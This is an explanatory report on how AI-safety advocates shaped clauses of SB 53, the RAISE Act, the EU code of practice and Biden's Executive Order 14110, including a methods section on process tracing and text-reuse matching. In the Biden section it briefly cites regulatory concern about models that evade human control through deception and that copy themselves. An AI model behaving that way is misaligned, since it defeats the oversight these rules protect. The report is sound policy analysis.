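# Which provisions of enacted AI laws came from AI safety advocates

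## The laws, the safety groups, and what it means for a clause to come from one

Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have adopted rules aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The main ones are two state laws (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, and a series of White House orders and agreements. The state laws and the code overlap a good deal. All three cover how developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how serious incidents are reported to a public body.

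Over the same years, a fairly small set of nonprofit groups pressed for rules of this kind. These AI safety advocates worry that advanced AI could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape its developers' control. Some helped write bills and others only commented on drafts, while similar ideas circulated among academics, officials and the AI companies. So a clause that a safety group likes did not necessarily come from that group. Tracing a clause's origin requires drafts, testimony and committee records, as well as a careful definition of "came from".

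### The instruments and where they stand

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. His office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credited the recommendations of an expert Working Group that he had convened after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law also includes protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million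 per violation, but the law creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes, as the law firm Skadden noted in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, then signed a second bill on 27 March 2026 that rewrote much of it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the final text as close to California's, but with a shorter deadline for incident reports (72 hours instead of 15 days) and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, the act is binding and carries civil penalties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has had to comply with it.

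The EU code of practice, by contrast, is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the AI Act classifies as models "with systemic risk". The code creates no binding obligations itself but offers a way to meet those in the AI Act, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explained in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means and may attract closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose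 models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Commission's timetable, its AI Office can enforce them against new models from August 2026 and against older ones from August 2027.

The American executive actions differ more from one another. NOTUS reported that President Joe Biden's 2023 order required information-sharing with the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and his later measures rely mostly on companies' consent.

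| Date | Action | What it asks of developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Mandatory information-sharing | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 (Trump) | Nothing directly; it sets the Justice Department against state AI laws | In force |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (Trump) | Voluntary government access to some models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them | In force |
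| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says its section on model releases may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. But the administration has not relied only on companies' consent. It also required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

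SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the September accord, which Mascellino (2026) covered in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

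Federal law could still displace, or preempt, the state laws. Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the attorney general did so in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) listed the year's main attempts at preemption as an order, a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

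SB 53 and the RAISE Act still stood in late 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) lists both as enacted laws, along with a newer one from Illinois. The best-known lawsuits concern other laws. Trump's order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), and Colorado replaced that act before any court had ruled on the suits against it. Elon Musk's company xAI has also challenged a California law, AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

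Congress is the more serious threat to these laws. A bipartisan House draft from June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*) and a Senate draft (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) would both have overridden state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill at the end of November, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since proposed that more protective state laws should survive.

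### Frontier models and compute thresholds

In ordinary usage, a frontier model is a highly capable general model close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. Because that definition is too vague for a statute, legislators have mostly relied on a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a rule applies. California and New York both use 10^26, a figure that had appeared in Biden's 2023 order. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need about three years to perform that many. Both states reserve the heavier duties for companies that meet the compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million.

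Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before anyone has tested the model, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047 argued that such a threshold could come to capture routine models while missing smaller ones that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. A separate Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposed regulating the large companies rather than their models. SB 53 addresses the problem by having a state department recommend updated definitions each year. Trump's June 2026 order sets no compute figure. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

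### Who counts as a safety advocate

In this report, a safety advocate is an organisation, or a person working for one, that campaigns or advises on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Four groups fit this definition fairly clearly. Encode began as a student movement and now lobbies on AI legislation. The Secure AI Project works on bills in state legislatures. The Center for AI Safety is a research and advocacy nonprofit best known for a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in the same year calling for a pause in training the largest models.

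Many other actors are hard to classify as safety groups or not. RAND is a research institute that studies many subjects, often for government clients, and catastrophic AI risk is only one of them. Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk as much as most nonprofits do, but it also sells frontier models and has to obey the resulting rules. University centres vary. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley formally supported SB 53, but so did the University of California, which few people would call a safety group. Individual scientists can be hard to classify too. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a pioneer of deep learning who is both an academic authority and a prominent voice on catastrophic risk.

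The results depend on how strictly we define a safety-advocate origin. Both the governor and the bill's backers credited SB 53 to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Two university scientists and a former state supreme court justice led that work, so on a strict definition, a clause that follows the report has an academic origin. But the draft's reviewers included Bengio and a researcher from the Center for Governance of AI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Anyone who counts those two as safety advocates can trace the same clause partly to safety advocates, although commenting on a draft report is a much smaller role than writing a law. Because such cases are disputable, it is better to name borderline actors than to include them in a total.

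### Idea, wording and survival

A clause can come from a group in more than one sense, since the group may have proposed the idea, written the text, or kept it from being deleted. A different party may have done each. Suppose that a state bill requires developers to log every emergency shutdown of a model. A professor had proposed such logs in a journal some years earlier, and a lawyer at a safety group wrote the sentence that the legislator's staff put into the bill. In the final week, a trade association asked the legislator to delete it, and a labour union argued successfully for keeping it.

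Three groups could truthfully claim the same clause if one proposed the idea, another drafted the wording, and a third kept it from being cut. Publications usually show when the idea was proposed, and drafts show who wrote the wording, if anyone kept them. It is often hardest to establish who kept the clause in the bill, because the decisive conversation may have been private and unrecorded.

Each tracing gets one of four grades, depending on the evidence. A tracing is documented when a record or a named insider ties the clause to the group. It is probable when the group had already published a matching text and had access to the drafters. It is possible when the only evidence is similarity. For example, if a 10^26 threshold appeared in a group's proposal and later in a bill, the tracing would be no more than possible, since any drafter could have taken the number from Biden's order. A tracing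 is unsupported when there is no evidence for it, or when the evidence points elsewhere. Each sense of "came from" is graded separately. In the shutdown example, a surviving email could document that the safety group wrote the wording, while any claim that the idea came from the group would be unsupported.

### Sponsors and chapter amendments

Access to the drafters depends partly on legislative procedure. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it, while the legislator who introduces the bill is its author. In New York, "sponsor" normally means the legislator. California's official analyses name a bill's sponsors on a line headed "source". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener was the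 bill's author.

That line is good evidence that two safety groups were close to the drafting, but it covers the whole bill and does not show who supplied any particular clause. One sponsor, Economic Security California Action, has a broader economic agenda, so a clause known to come from a sponsor may not have come from a safety group. Being listed as a supporter is weaker evidence, because an organisation can join the list without proposing any text. SB 53 had about four dozen supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, several unions, the California Democratic Party and Common Sense Media.

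New York's use of chapter amendments also complicates tracing. A chapter amendment is a follow-up bill that changes a newly signed law on terms the governor and the legislature agreed to as a condition of the signature. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in the accompanying memorandum to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreed changes followed in March, so for about three months the statute on the books differed from the version everybody expected to apply. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) therefore analysed the expected version.

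Tracing the RAISE Act's provisions means examining both the bill that the legislature passed and the text that replaced much of it. Wiley Rein found that the final section on safety frameworks uses the same language as California's law. New York may therefore have copied wording from groups that worked only on the California law, and the statute may retain little from groups that shaped the original New York bill.

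### What a tracing leaves open

Even if perfect records showed that a safety group wrote a given clause, the law might have included it without that group, because other people may have been about to write something similar. This is especially plausible for the duty to publish a safety framework, which CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, found at the centre of an emerging consensus across several states' bills. The Secure AI Project's letter in support of SB 53, reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, described the bill's framework requirement as in line with commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. If that is right, Wiener's staff might have produced much the same rule from the Working Group's report and the companies' existing documents. Comparing texts would also miss the influence of a group that persuaded a legislator to introduce a bill at all,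 though that group may have changed the law more than whoever drafted its clauses.

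## How a clause is traced: comparing drafts, weighing testimony and testing rival explanations

An investigator can trace a clause by listing the people who might plausibly have supplied it, working out what evidence each of them would have left, and looking for that evidence. Investigators use this method, which political scientists call process tracing, because they can't rerun a legislative session without a particular lobbyist to see whether the clause still appears. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and read in light of specific hypotheses. Software can help by finding matching passages in thousands of bills, although a match alone doesn't show who wrote the passage first.

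### Four tests for a piece of evidence

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted evidence by how much it can prove. Collier's version classifies each clue by whether it must exist if a hypothesis is true, and whether it would be enough to prove the hypothesis. The table applies the four resulting tests to the invented clause on logging emergency shutdowns. The hypothesis is that a lawyer at a safety group wrote the clause for the legislator.

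| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group praised shutdown logs in a newsletter before the bill appeared | Slight support | Slight doubt |
| Hoop | The lawyer was working on the bill by the date of the first draft with the clause | The hypothesis survives but remains unconfirmed | The hypothesis fails |
| Smoking gun | The lawyer emailed the sentence to the legislator's office the day before it entered the draft | Confirmation | Some doubt, but the lawyer may have used the phone |
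| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting log names the sentence's only author | Confirmation, and every rival fails | The hypothesis fails |

Single clues of the doubly decisive kind are rare, but several weaker ones together can be just as conclusive. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies from a blow to the head. Hoop tests clear two suspects, a man seen near the stable and the trainer himself. That leaves the horse, which only a few weaker clues implicate directly. Elimination also works for tracing clauses, provided that the list of possible sources is complete. This is harder to ensure for a bill that dozens of organisations lobbied on than for the few suspects in the story.

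Collier also warns against treating the categories as rigid. In the story, the trainer was carrying a surgical knife, which proves that he meant to harm the horse if carrying one is extraordinarily odd, but only suggests it if carrying one is somewhat odd. James Mahoney points out that hoop tests and smoking guns both become straws in the wind when there is doubt about them. The lawyer's email would be much weaker evidence if the lawyer might have been forwarding a professor's text. An early draft without the lawyer's involvement rules the lawyer out only if its date is reliable.

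### Putting odds on rival explanations

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, drop the four labels altogether, on the grounds that evidence supports a hypothesis to a greater or lesser degree and does not simply pass or fail. They use Bayes' rule instead:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

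The prior odds are how much more plausible the first hypothesis was than the second before the new evidence E. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. If E is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Rival explanations have to be specific. Fairfield and Charman imagine finding a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is weak evidence if the only other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, but much stronger if the only other suspect is a stranger. Likewise, "the safety group didn't write it" is too vague to test, whereas "the legislator's staff wrote it" and "a company's lawyer wrote it" each predict particular traces. When two parties may have written a clause together, joint authorship can be a separate hypothesis.

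Suppose staff write most bills in this legislature, so the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the group's lawyer, rather than the staff, wrote the shutdown clause. A newspaper then reports, citing an insider, that the lawyer wrote it. The investigator puts the chance of such a report at 20% if the lawyer did write the clause and at 5% if the staff did, since insiders can be mistaken or boastful. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 1/3 × 4, or 4 to 3. The report therefore raises the probability that the lawyer wrote the clause from 25% to about 57%.

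Now suppose a second newspaper runs the same story from the same insider. Multiplying by 4 again would count one person's word twice and wrongly raise the odds to 16 to 3, or 84%. The second ratio should instead compare how likely the second report was, *given the first*, if the story is true and if it is false. Someone who has told one reporter will often tell another, whether or not the story is true. If the chance of a second report is 60% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 57%. If the second reporter's checks would have stopped a false story a little more often, so that the chance is 60% for a true story and 50% for a false one, the probability rises only to about 62%.

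Dependence between sources can also be harder to see. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a researcher interviews an informant and later finds an older news article that tells the same story. The interview cannot have influenced the article, but the informant may have learned the story from the article. Fairfield and Charman recommend always treating testimony as "this source stated X", not as X.

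A dated email with the clause attached would be much stronger evidence. If its chance is 30% under the first hypothesis and 0.3% under the second, the ratio is 100 and the odds rise from 4:3 to about 133:1. Fairfield and Charman express such ratios in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm, which makes the first newspaper report worth 6 decibels and the email 20. They suggest treating roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. By that standard, they find that one published illustration of a "smoking gun", which used the same 20% and 5% as the newspaper report, was too weak to count as one.

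These percentages are invented, and real ones would be partly guesswork, as Fairfield and Charman acknowledge. They value the method for showing exactly where two researchers disagree and for training intuition. Later critics questioned whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and Charman, Fairfield and Bennett defended it in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021). Even without numbers, the rule about repeated testimony is useful for AI legislation, where many accounts may go back to a few participants.

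### Finding copied text

Wording is easier to test than ideas, because copying leaves a trace in the text. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014), Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp developed a method for finding copied text and applied it to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health care law. They collected every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10 and split them into 119,704 distinct sections, or about 7.2 billion possible pairs.

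Comparing all of those pairs closely would have taken too long, so the researchers first narrowed them to pairs of sections that shared at least five ten-word sequences, not counting very common ones. That left about 1.6 million pairs.

They scored these with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It performs a *local* alignment, meaning that it looks for the best-matching stretch within two texts and ignores whatever surrounds it. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched character subtracts 1. Where one text has extra words, opening the gap costs 5 points and every character in it costs another 0.5. Formally, the algorithm fills in a grid using the rule

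H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + W, E(i, j), F(i, j)}

H(i, j) is the best score for an alignment ending at character i of one text and character j of the other. W is 2 if those characters match and −1 if they don't, and E and F are the best scores if the alignment ends with a gap in one text or the other. The zero lets a new alignment start anywhere, so the method can find a copied passage even when the texts open differently.

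Take a safety group's invented model clause and the clause in a later bill, with hyphens marking the gap:

```
shall log each emergency shutdown for 5 years
shall log each ----------shutdown for 3 years
```

Including spaces, 34 characters match, which gives 68 points. Subtracting 1 for the changed number and 10 for the ten-character gap (5 + 10 × 0.5) leaves a total of 57.

Real matches have to be much longer. To set a threshold, the researchers and an assistant judged 3,400 alignments by hand, and a score of 1,046 best separated shared policy ideas from the rest. A perfect match needs 523 characters, perhaps 85 words, to reach that score, so a copied one-sentence clause would fall short. The score is also a poor guide to legal importance. Changing five years to three lowers the example's score by only 3 points, even though it would let a developer discard its records two years earlier.

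The method also has to remove boilerplate, the standard language that appears in many unrelated bills. In the first round, the system found 97% of the true matches, but about a third of the matches it flagged were false, mostly because of boilerplate it missed. The researchers then gave it more examples of boilerplate, including text that recurred across 50 or more sections. They also kept only passages containing "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", which usually mark a legal command.

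Wilkerson and colleagues count reporting mandates and whistleblower protections as boilerplate because such provisions are usually peripheral to a bill. In SB 53 they are among the main provisions, so this filter, which was built for health care bills, could delete some of the clauses whose origin is in question.

For the Affordable Care Act, the method matched 312 of 432 substantive sections to earlier bills. About a quarter of those bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican opposed the law. One matched section requires employers to give nursing mothers break time, a requirement that also appeared in bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney. Maloney separately claimed the provision as hers and Merkley's on her website. The earlier text and the claim together make a stronger case than either alone, and the researchers say that text reuse cannot establish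 cause.

### What studies of model bills found

The best-studied outside drafters are groups that write model bills for legislators in many states to introduce. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation, brings companies and state legislators together to draft them. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used a leaked ALEC scorecard to count 231 state enactments of the group's proposals in 1995. In the ten states where Hertel-Fernandez could identify sponsors, 53% of legislators had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

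Legislators with fewer resources relied on ALEC more. Those with no committee leadership posts were predicted to take 17% of their bills from it, compared with 7% for those with three or more. Findings like this can inform the prior odds of outside authorship, which is more plausible when a legislator has little staff and the subject is technical.

Hertel-Fernandez's main source was ALEC's own account of its success. He argued that ALEC had less reason to exaggerate in an internal document, and he checked the ten states' laws against the proposals and found a match for nearly all of them. The matches confirm the resemblance but don't show that each law would have failed without ALEC. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, his later paper with Kashin, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. It estimated that legislators had derived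 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the proposals.

"Copy, Paste, Legislate", a broader 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, compared more than 2,100 model bills from groups across the political spectrum with nearly a million bills introduced over about eight years. At least 10,000 bills were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of those became law. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the software looked for shared strings of six or more words, and the reporters counted only bills that scored at least 80 out of 100. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores were probably copied too.

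The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Twenty said they didn't know the source or had written at least part of the bill themselves, and five insisted the work was their own even though passages matched a model almost word for word. A legislator's sincere claim of authorship is therefore weak evidence against a close textual match.

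### When a match points to the wrong author

Two texts can match because both draw on a third. The Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool for state bills, found that a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly. Wisconsin's drafters may have copied Louisiana's bill, or both states may have used the same model bill. The dates show only that Louisiana didn't copy Wisconsin. The same doubt applies to any phrase that the amended RAISE Act shares with both California's law and a safety group's proposal.

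Matching also misses ideas that drafters reword. "A developer must keep a record whenever it turns off a model in a crisis" creates much the same duty as the invented model clause, but would get a low matching score. Some legislators reword on purpose. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he would take ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin tried to catch such cases by training their classifier to recognise shared concepts as well as shared wording.

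Even a correct match may identify only the most recent source of a clause. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, promoted a "Right to Try" bill to give terminally ill patients access to experimental drugs. It passed in 41 states and then in Congress. A text search would lead to Goldwater as the source. But Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, had approached Goldwater about the issue, and one of the chain's consultants said he invented the bill's name. Similarly, a safety group's proposal could have come from AI companies' voluntary commitments.

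### What each kind of record can show

The table ranks the main sources by how well they can show who supplied a clause's wording.

| Rank | Source | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records requests | Who sent which text to whom, and when | Offices may have kept nothing, or may withhold it |
| 2 | Dated drafts | When words entered or left a bill | They rarely name an author |
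| 3 | Committee analyses | The official reason for an amendment | They may credit an idea without saying who asked for it |
| 4 | Testimony | What a group publicly requested or opposed | It often comes after the text exists |
| 5 | Interviews | Private bargaining that left no paper | Faulty memory and self-interest |

"Copy, Paste, Legislate" cites an email of the kind a records request might produce. In March 2017 the office of the speaker of Wisconsin's Assembly sent the legislature's drafting staff Goldwater's model bill on campus speech and asked for it to be "drafted as stated". The resulting bill copied the model nearly verbatim. The email ties the bill to that particular text, a link that comparing the two documents could only have suggested.

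Committee analyses are usually less specific. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described an amendment requiring annual third-party audits from 2030 as implementing the Working Group's recommendations. This is strong evidence of where the idea came from, but it doesn't show whether the committee's staff, the bill's author or an outside group suggested making the recommendation a legal duty.

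Witnesses may not disclose their affiliations when they testify. One lawyer testified in at least 13 states for an ALEC bill on asbestos lawsuits, and in several of those states nobody told the legislators that he belonged to ALEC. Interviews have problems too, but they may be the only source on who kept a clause in a bill.

Nearly everyone who gives an account has something to gain from it. Advocates want to show donors and members that their work succeeds. ALEC, whose members included companies paying thousands of dollars a year, told members in one newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high." Opponents benefit from the same story when they want to portray a law as a special interest's work, while legislators may prefer to present themselves as the authors. If a group would claim credit 90% of the time when it had written a clause and 60% of the time when it hadn't, its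 claim is only weak evidence that it wrote the clause (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight, such as when a group says that someone else wrote a popular clause.

A brief search found no published study that applies process tracing to SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU code or the executive actions. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes the nearest work on AI legislation. Researchers on that project classified 1,116 state AI bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 became law, and are studying what predicts passage and whether states influence their neighbours. Because they analyse whole bills, they can detect states converging on similar rules but can't identify who first wrote them.

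## Biden's 2023 executive order: RAND and the duty to report large training runs

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, very large AI models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), an article in a George Washington University law journal, calls the order the first living example of a compute threshold. Four months before the order, the head of the RAND Corporation had asked Congress for a similar reporting duty with the same threshold, 10^26 operations. After the order came out, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House written drafts.

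RAND is therefore a likely source for part of the order. But it is only a borderline case of an AI safety group, and Biden ordered much less than RAND's experts had recommended.

### From the testimonies to the order

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until June 2022. His testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), proposed that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. The same day, his colleague Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. In the email, which Politico described in its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers,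 that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the document had not been final.

By summer Matheny had lowered the threshold. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to the House Science Committee on 22 June, Matheny (2023) said companies should have to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave example thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He also wanted developers to assess risks before training and test models before release.

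On 19 September, Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations that built on Matheny's testimony. Alstott used 10^26 for a different purpose, as the threshold above which developers would have to protect their models from theft. The figure appears only in his written statement. When he spoke, he referred to models "several times larger than any AI system made today", according to the official hearing record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

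### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny that the order captured "all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) compares the testimony with the order only in a footnote and does not go through the recommendations one by one. The relevant parts of *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) are section 4.2, on large models and computing, and section 4.4, on biological and other weapons.

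| Alstott's recommendation | What sections 4.2 and 4.4 did | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check customers who run very large computations | Made owners report clusters above 10^20 operations per second; planned checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partial |
| Require security against theft for models above 10^26 operations | Made developers report what security they had | Partial |
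| Require independent assessments, with power to hold back unsafe models | Made developers report the results of safety tests | Slight |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
| Require customer checks by sellers of gene synthesis services and machines | Planned screening standards, which federally funded researchers' suppliers would have to follow | Partial |
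| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Covered screening in the same standards, with no set length | Partial |

Cluster reporting is the closest match, although the numbers differ. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format commonly used for training. The order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second therefore equals about 100,000 H100s, ten times Alstott's figure and a hundred times Matheny's. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. The duty covered only machines in a single data centre with network connections above 100 gigabits per second, a detail neither man had mentioned.

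The customer checks changed more. Alstott wanted them for anyone running a very large computation on a big cluster, and Matheny had proposed writing them into federal contracts with cloud companies. Biden instead told the Commerce Department to propose rules about foreign customers. American cloud providers would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records such as payment details and internet addresses.

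Executive Order 13984 matches those rules better than RAND's testimony does. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, to deal with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Biden's order takes its definitions of cloud services from it and relies on the same national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which explains why the checks covered only foreigners. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in the same month as Biden's order, also proposed customer checks by computing providers, but it suggested a threshold at the level of models such as GPT-4, while the order used 10^26 operations. RAND may be the source for extending the checks to AI training, but its testimony doesn't account for their design.

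Alstott asked for a requirement that companies protect their models. The order only required them to report what protections they had, so a company with poor security would have complied by reporting it accurately.

The biggest difference is that the order gave no official the power to stop a release. Alstott had compared his proposed assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and told senators that government could give a model "a green light or a red light". The order instead required developers to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability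 to copy itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security also had to recommend ways to regulate models that posed weapons risks, which left any licensing for later.

This omission is weak evidence against RAND's influence, because the White House had a legal reason to leave out licensing no matter who drafted the section. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the reporting duty rests on the power to gather information under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Alstott himself had told the senators that no part of government had clear authority over an AI that would predictably get millions of people killed, and that Congress should create that authority.

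Neither section of the order has a counterpart to the safe harbour. Section 4.3 set up a board of outside experts to advise Homeland Security on AI incidents and other subjects, but did not protect companies that disclosed their own safety problems.

The order's gene synthesis provisions address the same subjects as Alstott's last two recommendations but require much less. Alstott wanted every provider to check its customers and screen their purchases. The order directed the White House science office to "encourage" providers to screen, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy from providers that did. It refers to "manufacturers" but never mentions benchtop synthesizers, the small machines Alstott wanted to cover.

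RAND was also far from alone in wanting this provision, so it is only a possible source. The order refers to existing government guidance on the subject. At Alstott's hearing, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that interventions such as DNA screening probably deserved higher priority than limiting what chatbots could explain.

Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as he put it. The order took up five of Alstott's six subjects, usually in a weaker form, and left out the safe harbour. Cruz also picked the less revealing testimony, because Alstott's six recommendations don't include the order's best-known duty, reporting training runs above 10^26 operations. In his June testimony, Matheny called for reports on training runs, trained models and computing clusters together. Section 4.2 of the order requires information on the same three things.

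### What the testimonies do not explain

Several details of section 4.2 do not appear in either man's testimony. The most important is a second threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. It is a thousandth of the general threshold because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. Alstott spoke at length about biological weapons but proposed no such rule.

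A September 2023 proposal by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, used the number 10^23 to define a middle tier of general-purpose models. That tier had nothing to do with biology, so a search for the number alone would have produced a false match.

The order also defined the models it covered partly by whether they could evade "human control or oversight" through deception, and sought information on their capacity for "self-replication or propagation". Safety advocates often raise these dangers, and Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* described the order as a triumph for people who think AI could threaten humanity's existence, but that description doesn't establish who wrote the text. The similarity to advocates' concerns makes a safety group a possible source of these phrases. RAND might also have suggested them, or the biological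 threshold, in unpublished drafts.

### What insiders said about the drafting

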